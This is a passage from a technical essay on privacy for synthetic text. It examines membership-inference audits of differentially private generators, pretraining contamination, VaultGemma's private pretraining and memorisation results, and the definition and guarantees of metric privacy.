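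The attack reached an AUC of 0.82 on financial news from a fine-tuned generator without differential privacy. Results were erratic when differential privacy was added. On social media posts about drug side effects, the AUC was 0.39 at ε = 4, worse than chance, and 0.58 at ε = 0.5, although a smaller ε should mean less leakage. Sun and colleagues say sampling variation may explain part of this.

Sun and colleagues also found narrow ranges of false-positive rates in which the attack seemed to beat the theoretical limit at ε = 0.5. With about 50 members and 50 non-members, this is weak evidence. At a false-positive rate of 10%, an attack within the limit can catch at most 16.5% of members, or about eight of the fifty, while guessing catches five on average. It would not be unusual for guessing to catch nine by chance and so exceed the limit. Sun and colleagues caution that such estimates rest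 on few errors.

Sun and colleagues extended the method in their subgroup audit of September 2026. Their four datasets were discharge summaries, the posts about side effects, financial news and European Union laws. They tested three generators built on the same billion-parameter model. The first fine-tunes the model with DP-SGD, the second, Aug-PE, selects texts by noisy votes, and the third, EPSVec, steers the model with a noisy vector. For each combination of dataset, generator and privacy level, they produced 100 releases and computed 32 scores based on shared wording or embeddings. They reported the score with the highest AUC.

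Fine-tuning without differential privacy leaked heavily. The best AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83 on three of the datasets, but only 0.64 on the discharge summaries. On those three datasets, the attack identified 34% to 61% of the outliers at a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and the attacker with only the released text did almost as well as the others. The outliers were real records that occurred once in the private data, so repeated canaries cannot explain the leakage.

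With DP-SGD, the best AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. Sun and colleagues conclude that differential privacy removes most of the leakage but that membership remains detectable at every ε they tested.

### Does leakage persist under differential privacy?

The conclusion does not follow from these figures, because the best of 32 scores would usually exceed 0.5 even if the releases held no trace of the targets. With m members and n non-members, the AUC of an uninformative score varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

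√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

A score that carries no information about membership has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.058 for 50 members and 50 non-members. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. An auditor who tries 32 such scores and reports the best one should therefore expect an AUC of about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62.

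Two details of the audit lower this figure somewhat. Many of the 32 scores measure nearly the same thing, so they give fewer independent chances of a high AUC. Ten independent scores would give an average best AUC of 0.59. Sun and colleagues also averaged each AUC over 50 rounds with different non-members, which could reduce the standard error to no less than 0.041 because the members and releases stayed the same. At that standard error, 32 independent scores would give an average best AUC of 0.58.

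Each of the first three rows in the table averages the best AUCs that Sun and colleagues report for the four datasets and three types of attacker. The last row comes from a second attack on the DP-SGD releases, one that combined all 32 scores.

| | No DP | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, best score | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Aug-PE, best score | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
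| EPSVec, best score | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| DP-SGD, cross-validated attack | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Apart from DP-SGD without noise, the best-score results are all close to 0.59, about what selection alone would produce. They do not fall as ε falls, and for Aug-PE and EPSVec, removing the noise altogether makes no difference.

The financial news results suggest a further source of error. For the attacker with only the release, the best AUC was 0.61 for both Aug-PE and EPSVec at all five privacy settings. Two generators that work so differently are unlikely to leak exactly the same amount at every setting. Sun and colleagues reused the same non-members throughout, and probably the same members. If the members happened to use more common wording, an uncalibrated score would favour them whatever the release contained.

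The cross-validated attack in the last row avoids choosing a score in hindsight. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the 32 scores of some records and tested it on others, so it never scored a record it had trained on. Without differential privacy, this attack still reached an AUC of 0.70 to 0.79 on the three datasets that leaked most. Under DP-SGD, its AUC averaged 0.51 over the 48 combinations of dataset, attacker and ε, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Sun and colleagues present this attack as a negative result because it rarely beat the best single score, but it is the only one of their attacks that a real attacker could carry out as tested.

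The theoretical limits also make the higher AUCs hard to interpret as leakage. At ε = 0.5, the best AUCs for DP-SGD were 0.57, 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65 on the four datasets. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, no attack can have a true AUC above 0.62, and three of the four figures exceed that. However, the audit's game replaces the target with another record. If ε = 0.5 refers to adding or removing a record, as is usual for DP-SGD, then ε for a replacement is 1 and the limit rises to 0.73, which is above all four figures.

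That ceiling applies to the worst mechanism that satisfies the guarantee. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise and leaks less than that. If we treat the whole training run as a single release with Gaussian noise and use the audit's very small δ, the ceiling falls below 0.6, even when the game replaces a record. This ceiling is approximate, but it means a correct implementation should not produce a true AUC of 0.65. Either the implementation is faulty or chance inflated the figure, and the cross-validated result makes chance the more likely explanation.

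Sun and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the best-score figures a worst-case audit in hindsight, and warn that their narrow confidence intervals account only for the choice of non-members. The corpora are small, with 604 to 5,102 records, and the groups of target records contain only 16 to 71. But the claim that membership stays detectable at every ε needs a test that accounts for the choice of score. They could choose the score using half of the releases and report its AUC on the other half.

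These results don't rule out leakage. The cross-validated attack had only tens of members to learn from and could easily miss a weak signal. Even with a single score chosen in advance, an auditor would need about 800 releases to detect an AUC of 0.55 80% of the time. Generating 100 releases for one setting took Sun and colleagues 27 to 30 hours on a graphics processor.

### Which records are exposed

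Sun and colleagues also measured each record's exposure, defined as its average score when it was in the private data minus its average score when it was not. Under differential privacy, the most exposed tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the total positive exposure, compared with the 10% that an even spread would give. From this, they inferred that the remaining risk falls on a few records.

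Pure noise would give almost the same result. If each record's exposure were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the top tenth would hold about 44% of the positive total, because half the records would fall below zero and contribute nothing. Fine-tuning without differential privacy is a more informative comparison. In that case, a median of 82% of the records had positive exposure and the top tenth held 30% of the positive total, so most of the outliers leaked.

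Sun and colleagues then tested whether a data holder could predict which records were exposed. They examined five attributes: length, distance from the average embedding, similarity to the nearest other record, the share of rare phrases, and the density of names and numbers. None of the 210 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, but each group of records was too small to detect a correlation weaker than about 0.33 to 0.5. When they pooled 337 randomly chosen records, those with a near-duplicate in the private data were slightly less exposed under DP-SGD, with a correlation of −0.17.

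The ranking of records also differed between generators. Sun and colleagues infer that exposure depends on the mechanism, and recommend auditing every release to find the records at risk. But if the exposure measured under differential privacy is mostly noise, no attribute could predict it, and an audit of this size would not find those records.

Without differential privacy, outliers among the European laws were much easier to detect than random laws, but outliers among the discharge summaries and the posts were slightly harder to detect than random ones. In a direct comparison on the laws, the attack detected 50% of outliers and 12% of random records at a 5% false-positive rate.

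In a similar comparison on the posts, under DP-SGD at ε = 4, the AUC was 0.13 higher for outliers than for random records (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). This is the audit's strongest sign of uneven protection, but leakage may not be the cause. Both groups were compared with the same mixed set of non-members, so a score that tends to be higher for unusual text would give outliers a higher AUC even if nothing had leaked.

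### Separating disclosure from coincidence

An AUC does not tell the hospital what has leaked. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, look for the content itself, such as a patient's phone number in a synthetic note. The difficulty is that a generator can produce a real phone number by accident. Their audit measures how often this happens:

1. Assign each person's record at random to a training half or a held-out half, and generate the synthetic text from the training half only.
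2. List the details that belong to exactly one person in the two halves together, such as an account number or a run of 11 to 20 words.
3. Count how many details from each half appear in the synthetic text.

The generator never used the held-out half, so matches with it are coincidences, which Amin and colleagues call phantom disclosures. They can occur because the generator has learned a common pattern, such as a local area code, or because the underlying model learned the detail during pretraining.

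A model fine-tuned without differential privacy on half of a financial dataset containing invented personal details produced text with 763 details that each belonged to only one person in the dataset. Of these, 492 came from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. Since the split was random, about 271 of the training matches were probably also coincidences. Training therefore accounts for roughly 221 matches, and counting all 763 would overstate the leakage more than threefold. A coincidental match can still cause harm, because anyone who dials a published phone number reaches its real owner.

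The counts also give a lower bound on ε. Suppose an attacker guesses that everyone whose unique details appear in the release was in the training half. If the halves are equal in size and the release satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the same expression as the AUC ceiling. If significantly more of the guesses are correct, the true ε must be larger than the one assumed. The test needs no canaries or reference models, and it works on a single release produced by any method.

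Amin and colleagues applied it to text rewritten by a commercial model that was told to leave out personal details and avoid copying sentences. In rewritten job postings, 121 unique personal details survived, 116 from the training half and 5 from the held-out half. This split rules out any ε below 2.3 at 95% confidence. Unusual meanings survived even where the wording changed. Among the 5% of records least similar to any others, comparing embeddings gave an AUC of 0.93 for newspaper comments and 0.86 for tweets. The canary method of Meeus and colleagues gave an AUC of 0.51 on both, so an auditor relying on it would have judged these rewrites nearly safe.

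With DP-SGD at ε = 10, the matches were split almost evenly between the training and held-out halves. In the financial data, 15 of the 26 matching personal details came from the training half, as did 7,269 of the 13,693 matching runs of words. One copied passage produces many overlapping runs, so the test allows for matches that cluster in a few records. If the matches were independent, the excess of runs from the training half would be very strong evidence of leakage. Amin and colleagues found no significant leakage from DP-SGD in any of their own tests.

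The canary method gave a significant result on one of the three DP-SGD datasets, with an AUC of 0.56, but it gave the same AUC on that dataset without differential privacy. An ε of 10 permits far more leakage than this, but the identical figures suggest a chance difference between the two groups of canaries, as with the financial news in the subgroup audit.

### What an audit can establish

An audit can show that a privacy guarantee is false. Suppose a hospital claims pure differential privacy with ε = 1, and an attacker makes ten accusations under the random split, all of them correct. The claim can be rejected at 95% confidence, because this would happen less than 5% of the time if the guarantee held. The error could be in the mathematics or the code, or a later step may have used the private records again. Audits are useful even when the proof is sound, since the program that runs may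 differ from the one the proof describes.

Refuting a large claimed ε takes far more evidence. Fifty correct accusations in a row show only that ε is at least 2.8. To show that it exceeds 8, an attacker would need about 8,900 in a row. A release at a claimed ε = 8 could therefore be much less private than promised and still pass any audit a hospital is likely to run.

Amin and colleagues say that their tests can formally disprove the claim that a release is private but cannot prove it. They are still reassured when an audit finds few disclosures, provided it tested for the right kinds. It is hard to know in advance which kinds those are. A search for copied phrases missed much of the leakage in the rewritten comments, and embedding similarity missed most of the traces that canaries left in film reviews.

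An audit also gives little information about any one person's exposure. A single release gives only one score for the ferry pilot's note, which is either in the hospital's corpus or not. To estimate how exposed her note is, the hospital would have to generate many releases with the note and many without it. Pooling her note with others gives a usable sample from fewer releases, but the result describes the group, and her exposure may differ because few notes in the corpus resemble hers.

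## What the guarantee leaves uncovered for web-scale corpora

The audits described above compared releases made with and without a target record, but every release started from the same pretrained generator. The audits therefore could not detect what the generator had learned about the target during pretraining, and the hospital's ε does not cover that either. The guarantee protects the ferry pilot fully only if the generator's pretraining data contained no text about her, the software firm trains only on the release, and her story appears in a single record.

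### A case where the guarantee holds

To meet these conditions, Kurakin's team pretrained their own generator on the Pile, a public text collection, after removing every run of 50 or more tokens that also occurred in the reviews and news they meant to protect. This also removed copies on other sites, which deleting the review datasets would have left in place. Earlier studies had used GPT-2 as the generator, and the team found that GPT-2's pretraining data contained some of the same "private" reviews.

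One of the classifiers was a small network trained only on the synthetic text, so the ε for the reviews applied to it in full. The cleaning still does not remove paraphrases or shorter quotations, and a forty-token passage can mention both a diagnosis and a flock of pigeons.

### A generator that already trained on the private text

Let W be the web corpus, θ the generator's weights after pretraining on W, and M(D, θ) the release made from the private corpus D. The hospital's guarantee treats θ as fixed:

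Pr[M(D, θ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′, θ) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose the ferry pilot's note had also leaked onto the web. The inequality would still limit how well anyone could tell whether the hospital used her note. But she probably cares more about the difference between her note being in both W and D and being in neither. Removing the note from W changes θ, and the inequality doesn't limit the effect of that change. The generator could memorise her note from W and reproduce it in the release without violating the guarantee.

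Fine-tuning with noise probably does not erase what a model memorized in pretraining. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with public pretraining data, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They had it write about 250 subjects whose articles were in the pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning set. Its factual accuracy was about the same whether or not the fine-tuning had used differential privacy. This evidence is indirect because the test measured factual accuracy, not memorization of a page's wording.

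In SynBench, Sun and colleagues examined how contamination affects the quality of synthetic text. They searched for exact copies of their private records in RedPajama, a public web-scale collection that stood in for Llama's training data, which Meta does not publish. The share of each dataset's records that they found had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the dataset's best MAUVE score under differential privacy. However, there were at most nine datasets, and they differ in other ways. Short posts, for example, are probably both more common on the web and easier to imitate than long legal decisions. Researchers have to sign an agreement to obtain the posts about drug side effects, yet 9.5% of them turned up in RedPajama, so restricting access to a dataset does not ensure that its contents are absent from the web.

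The second test controls for differences between datasets. Sun and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, whose training data is public, and the cancer research sentences of HoC. They separated 5,360 sentences that the model had been trained on from 4,299 that they could not find in its training data. They assembled private datasets of 4,000 sentences each from these two groups, raising the share of leaked sentences from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They fine-tuned a generator on each dataset with DP-SGD at ε = 4 and ran the whole series three times, which made 303 generators.

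Classifiers trained on the output were scored on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the same classifier trained on the real sentences. Going from no leaked sentences to all leaked sentences raised the score by 1.3 to 3.4 points, from about 39–44 to 43–45. The largest gain equals roughly two points of F1. The effect is statistically clear but small, at least with a model of this size. Contamination could still harm privacy, because a generator can reproduce one patient's note without making any classifier more accurate.

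Sun and colleagues also suggest that pretraining exposure might explain why their attack seemed to exceed the theoretical limit at some false-positive rates, but chance is the more likely cause. A coin flip decided only whether a record entered the private data, and the generator's pretraining was the same either way. The limit therefore applied however much the generator had memorized, so pretraining exposure cannot explain the result.

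A hospital that uses a commercial generator usually does not know what it was trained on, so it cannot run the check that Kurakin and colleagues ran. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that overlooking a component of the generator can weaken the privacy of the whole system.

### Raw text mixed back into training

Suppose the software firm's program keeps missing rare billing codes, and the firm asks the hospital for some real notes to add to the synthetic ones. The post-processing guarantee covers only computations that use the synthetic release alone, so patients whose real notes are added to the training data lose their protection in the firm's program. The other patients keep the original ε, provided their notes did not influence which real notes were selected.

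If the hospital picks a tenth of its notes at random to send, every patient has a one in ten chance of losing protection. That amounts to a δ of at least 0.1, compared with a typical setting of 0.00004 for 10,000 notes. The hospital might instead send the notes that the synthetic corpus covers worst, since those would help the program most. Choosing them means consulting the private notes again, and the ferry pilot's note would probably be among those sent.

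Raw text can re-enter web-scale training data without anyone choosing to add it. A developer might replace a patients' forum with a private synthetic version but still train on other sites in the crawl that quote the original posts. Even a developer who uses only synthetic text usually starts from a pretrained model that may have been trained on those posts.

### Thirty-two copies of one story

Suppose the ferry pilot tells the story of her illness on a site for pigeon keepers, and 31 other pages copy it. A developer produces a synthetic version of the crawl with ε = 1 for each page. By group privacy, the story has ε = 32, so its presence can make an outcome e³², or about 79 trillion, times as likely. The story's δ is about 46 trillion times the δ for a single page. Even a per-page δ of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore gives the story a δ above 1, and the guarantee sets no limit.

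This is a worst case, and Gaussian noise leaks less, so the table also shows the best possible attack on a single number released with Gaussian noise set to give ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one copy. Both columns show the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Copies | Limit under pure differential privacy | Best attack on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 10% |
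| 8 | 99.97% | 43% |
| 16 | over 99.9999% | 98% |
| 32 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

An attacker who has only synthetic text would do worse than this, but at 32 copies the guarantee no longer provides meaningful protection. To give the whole story ε = 1, the developer would need ε = 1/32 for each page, which takes roughly 32 times as much noise.

If all 32 pages are identical, deleting duplicates first leaves one in the crawl, and ε = 1 applies to the story. But copies on the web often differ. One site adds a headline, another quotes two paragraphs, and a commenter retells the story from memory. The ferry pilot may also write 32 different posts that each mention her birds and her lungs, and no duplicate filter would merge those. Covering them would require a guarantee for each person, so a developer would have to know whom every page is about.

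### The circle

Using synthetic text to protect an entire web corpus is circular, because fluent private text requires a strong generator, and strong generators are pretrained on unprotected web text, including the pages the developer wants to protect. Splitting the crawl does little to help. A generator pretrained on one half can produce a private version of the other, but the first half stays exposed, along with anything in the second half that also occurs in the first.

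Private training depends heavily on pretraining. In the earlier comparison of classifiers, private records added at most 7.5 points to what a public model achieved without them. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives a starker example from image recognition. The best private training without pretraining reached 39.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, at ε = 8. With pretraining on four billion web images, accuracy was 86.8% at ε = 1.

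One option is to pretrain only on carefully chosen text, such as Wikipedia or work by consenting authors. Tramèr and colleagues call it an open question whether this would bring similar benefits, because the value of pretraining seems to come mostly from huge, uncurated datasets.

### Whether public text needs protection

Most research on private fine-tuning assumes that web text is public and so needs no protection. Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the resulting models "privacy-preserving". They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1. A user named Peter W. types the beginning of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the messages, and that the number came from a report Peter had posted years earlier. The company is hypothetical, but GPT-2 had memorised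 this man's real number.

Peter had published it himself, but GPT-2 also trained on the transcript of a private political chat whose participants probably did not know they were being recorded. In another reported case, a coding assistant memorised a cryptocurrency wallet key that a programmer had accidentally uploaded, which allowed another user to withdraw money from the wallet.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm of publishing a text, even if anyone could already read it, because the model can spread information far beyond its original setting. They compare this with doxing, in which someone collects scattered personal details and posts them in one place. They acknowledge that this is a subjective moral argument, and that legal liability is a separate matter.

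The argument that web text is already public is persuasive for some texts. A phone number that comes up in an ordinary web search is hardly more exposed because a model can also produce it. The argument is much weaker for chat transcripts and wallet keys, whose owners never meant to publish them. It also fails when someone takes a page down, because a model that has memorised the page can still reproduce it. Developers cannot reliably sort a crawl into these categories, so calling all of it public assumes that the argument holds for every text.

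The critics are right about labelling, whatever one thinks about the harm. Anyone who reports an ε that covers only the fine-tuning data should state that limit. Otherwise, as Tramèr and colleagues warn, leaks from pretraining may reduce public trust in differential privacy even where it covers all the data, such as in a census.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that success on public benchmarks carries over to sensitive data, since the film reviews treated as private in these tests closely resemble the reviews in a web crawl. The poor results on HoC support this doubt. However, Tramèr and colleagues also cite later work in which publicly pretrained image models did reasonably well on chest X-rays after private fine-tuning. That work did not test private training from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the pretraining contributed.

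### Privacy from the first training step

The alternative is to use differential privacy during pretraining. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name, with one billion parameters and public weights, that Google trained this way. Google used DP-SGD on the 13-trillion-token dataset of web pages, code and scientific articles that it had used to train Gemma 2 without differential privacy. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

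That unit is smaller than it may appear. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each repeated sequence separately. A short page that occurs in seven sequences therefore has ε = 14, even if nobody else on the web copied it. The δ should be well below one divided by the number of records, but it is slightly above, since thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has no privacy guarantee.

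Private pretraining needs very large batches, because each step adds the same amount of noise however many examples are in the batch. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models the trade-off between computation, privacy and quality. Its main practical finding, according to Sinha and McKenna's summary on Google's research blog (*VaultGemma*, 2025), is that private training calls for a much smaller model and a much larger batch than usual. VaultGemma's training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per step. It processed some 53 trillion tokens in total, or about four passes over the data.

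The table compares the result with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a passage's ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models, which understates the gap on HellaSwag. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older design. The loss on trivia is expected under the guarantee because, as Sinha and McKenna explain, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many. When Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles, a smaller share of its claims was correct than with the ordinary Gemma models, so it does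 not simply leave out what it failed to learn. This is a serious weakness in a model used to generate clinical notes.

### What VaultGemma still memorised

Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples and found no matches, even allowing for small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount.

Random samples contain mostly text that occurs once, for which the guarantee is strongest. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model twice its size, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

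Google has not published the training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that it contained these passages, and they had no passages known to be absent from it for comparison. Some completions may therefore be lucky guesses. But VaultGemma once completed the second half of a long string of random-looking characters, which it could hardly have guessed. These results don't contradict the guarantee, because it weakens when a passage is repeated. An ε of 2 for one copy becomes 10 for five copies, and passages that recur in the Pile may have many more copies in a larger crawl.

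The same researchers also asked for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the 200 answers matched real people. They do not treat this as proof of memorisation, and with such common names the matches could easily be coincidence.

### Replacing the text or protecting the model

If a private corpus has never been online, fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained generator with differential privacy protects the people who need protection, and it takes far less computation than a new pretraining run. If the corpus is a web crawl, this approach doesn't protect anyone whose pages were in the generator's pretraining data. Pretraining the generator with differential privacy gives every sequence in the crawl a finite ε, but it requires much more computation, makes the generator much less capable, and still leaves widely copied text exposed.

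The two methods can work together. Text that VaultGemma generates carries the model's own guarantee by post-processing, so a developer could in principle use the model to produce a synthetic web corpus without the circularity. A hospital could also fine-tune it privately at ε = 1. By composition, a passage that fills one sequence in the crawl and one record at the hospital would then have a total ε of 3, with 2 from pretraining and 1 from fine-tuning, whereas a generator pretrained without differential privacy would give no finite total.

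The obstacle is quality, and larger private models have been slow to arrive. Google does not appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page describes only the one-billion-parameter model, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a November audit, still uses that model as the example of private pretraining.

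## Metric privacy: the definition and the guarantees that survive it

Most of the generators described so far rely on central differential privacy, in which a trusted holder has every record and adds the noise. That arrangement does not suit a patient who wants to alter her own note before sending it to anyone, or a hospital that wants to publish an altered version of each note. Local differential privacy covers these cases. The noise goes into each record separately, so the mechanism M takes a single text x as its input. For every pair of texts x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

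Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

At a small ε, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether the input was the ferry pilot's note, a consent form or any other text.

A mechanism that meets this requirement preserves little of the text. For example, a mechanism might process one word at a time from a vocabulary of 400,000, keeping the original with some fixed probability and otherwise picking another word at random. At ε = 1, it can keep the original only about seven times in a million. Keeping it half the time requires ε = 12.9. In *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) call local differential privacy impractical for words because any word must have a reasonable chance of turning into any other, and words with a related meaning are a tiny share of the vocabulary.

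Metric privacy requires a mechanism to hide small differences between texts well, but the requirement loosens as the texts get further apart, so large differences can show in the output.

### Hiding the street and revealing the city

The idea became popular as a way to protect locations. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes a person in Paris who asks an online service for nearby restaurants and is willing to reveal the city but not the exact address. Local differential privacy would require the service to receive almost the same message from a user in Paris as from one in London, which would make its recommendations useless. The paper instead lets the protection weaken in proportion to the distance between locations.

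The general definition comes from Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics*. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two possible inputs. A mechanism satisfies metric privacy, also called d_X-privacy, if for every pair of inputs and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The distance has to be a metric, which means that two different inputs are a positive distance apart, the distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).

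Suppose ε is 1 per kilometre. For two addresses 200 metres apart, no message can be more than 1.22 times as likely from one as from the other. For addresses three kilometres apart, the factor is 20. Paris and London are about 340 kilometres apart, so the factor is e³⁴⁰, which puts no practical limit on how well a message can distinguish the two cities.

Ordinary differential privacy is a special case of metric privacy. If the inputs are whole datasets and the distance is the number of records in which they differ (the Hamming distance), neighbouring datasets are at distance 1 and the limit is e^ε. If the inputs are single texts and any two different texts are at distance 1, the definition becomes local differential privacy. The strength of a metric privacy guarantee therefore depends on the choice of distance.

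The value of ε also has no meaning without a unit. As Andrés and colleagues point out, ε = 0.1 per metre is the same guarantee as ε = 100 per kilometre. Embeddings have no natural unit. Multiplying every vector by ten leaves the texts unchanged but divides the ε for a given level of protection by ten. The type of distance matters as well. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* stretches the noise along the directions in which word embeddings vary most, and its ε refers to a distance stretched in the same way. Feyisetan and colleagues, who use straight-line distance, warn that their ε is not comparable with the ε of local differential privacy, and they do not claim its traditional guarantee.

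### Noise with a random direction and a random length

The standard way to achieve metric privacy for vectors is the multidimensional Laplace mechanism. It adds a noise vector z whose probability density is proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. For an embedding or latent code with n numbers, Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, set out the procedure:

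1. Draw n numbers from a standard bell curve and divide them by the length of the vector they form. The result is a vector of length 1 that points in a uniformly random direction.
2. Draw a length r from the gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε, whose density is proportional to r^(n−1)·e^(−εr).
3. Multiply the direction by r and add the result to the code.

The factor r^(n−1) appears because the surface at distance r from a point grows with r. Doubling the radius doubles the circumference of a circle in two dimensions, but multiplies the corresponding surface in 128 dimensions by 2¹²⁷. The probability density is highest for very short noise vectors, but in high dimensions they occupy so little of the space that the length almost always falls near its mean of n/ε, with a standard deviation of √n/ε. On a map n is 2, so at ε = 1 per kilometre the reported position is on average two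 kilometres from the true one.

The privacy proof needs only the triangle inequality. The density of an output y is proportional to e^(−ε‖y − x‖) if the true code is x, and to e^(−ε‖y − x′‖) if it is x′. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(ε(‖y − x′‖ − ‖y − x‖)) ≤ e^(ε‖x − x′‖)

because y cannot be further from x′ than the route through x. The inequality holds at every output y, so it also holds for every set of outputs.

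Adding one-dimensional Laplace noise to each number separately gives a guarantee based on the sum of the differences between the individual numbers, which can be up to √n times the straight-line distance for n numbers. With 128 numbers, the exponent in the privacy bound could therefore be about eleven times as large for the same ε. Andrés and colleagues found that rounding numbers to a computer's limited precision can damage the guarantee, and they compensate by using slightly more noise.

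### Post-processing still holds

The earlier proof of post-processing carries over with ε·d(x, x′) in place of ε. For any computation f on the output and any set T of final results,

Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ T] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ T]

The exponent uses the distance between the original inputs, so the guarantee is the same whether f moves two outputs closer together or further apart.

Turning a noisy vector back into text preserves the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. Replacing the vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary, running a decoder on a noisy latent code, and asking a language model to repair the grammar are all computations on the output. *On the Anonymization of Differentially Private Location Obfuscation* (2018) uses the same argument to justify reporting "outside the area" whenever the noise pushes a position off the map. The guarantee also covers a model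 trained on the noisy texts.

The condition that private data must not be used again still applies, and it is easy to overlook with embeddings. Feyisetan and colleagues assume that the embedding model is independent of the texts it protects. If the hospital trained the encoder and decoder on its own notes, the decoder could reproduce memorised passages from them, and the noise on the codes would not limit this.

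### Composition and groups of records

Suppose the hospital publishes two noisy versions of the same code, with independent noise and parameters ε₁ and ε₂. The parameters add, as in ordinary differential privacy, so the limit for the pair of outputs is e^((ε₁ + ε₂)·d(x, x′)).

Systems that add noise word by word depend on this rule because each word in a note is a separate release. Feyisetan and colleagues define the distance between two texts of equal length as the sum of the distances between their corresponding words. The parameter for the whole text is then still ε, but the distance grows with the number of words that differ. Asghar and colleagues instead use mε as the parameter for m words and multiply it by the largest distance between corresponding words. Both approaches bound the privacy loss from the same text, and the sum gives a tighter bound when most of the words are the same.

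Suppose a discharge summary has 2,726 tokens, the average length in the MIMIC sample, and ε is 1 per unit of distance. If another note differs from it in one word, by 1 unit, the limit is e¹. If every token differs by 5 units, the exponent is 13,630. Noise on words can therefore hide whether the note said "pigeons" or "parrots", but the guarantee doesn't usefully limit how well an attacker can tell the ferry pilot's note from somebody else's.

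In *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026) report the total for each document to compare methods fairly. They start from 0.1, 1 and 5 per word, which look like familiar values of ε. Multiplying these by the average review lengths in their two datasets, 52 and 187 words, gives totals between 5.2 and 935 per document, which still have to be multiplied by a distance.

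Group privacy changes in a similar way. Under ordinary differential privacy, the exponent for replacing k records is kε, whatever the records contain. Under metric privacy, it is ε times the sum of the k distances, so the number of records no longer determines how well a group is protected. If a clerk corrects a minor detail in each of the ferry pilot's four notes and moves each code by 0.5 units, the exponent is 2ε. Replacing one of the notes with a stranger's note 20 units away gives 20ε.

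### Membership depends on the substitute

In the membership game with substitution, the referee puts either the target note x or a substitute x′ into the corpus. The other notes receive their own independent noise in both cases and give nothing away about the coin. For this one pair of notes, metric privacy is the same condition as pure differential privacy with ε·d(x, x′) in place of ε, so every limit on attacks carries over with that change. In particular, the ceiling on the AUC becomes

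e^(εd) / (1 + e^(εd))

where d is the distance between the target and its substitute. The table shows what a single mechanism with ε = 0.2 per unit permits.

| Distance to the substitute | ε·d | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 4 | 55% | 0.98 |

Under metric privacy, the hospital must state a distance with any limit it gives on membership inference, whereas under ordinary differential privacy one limit would apply to everybody.

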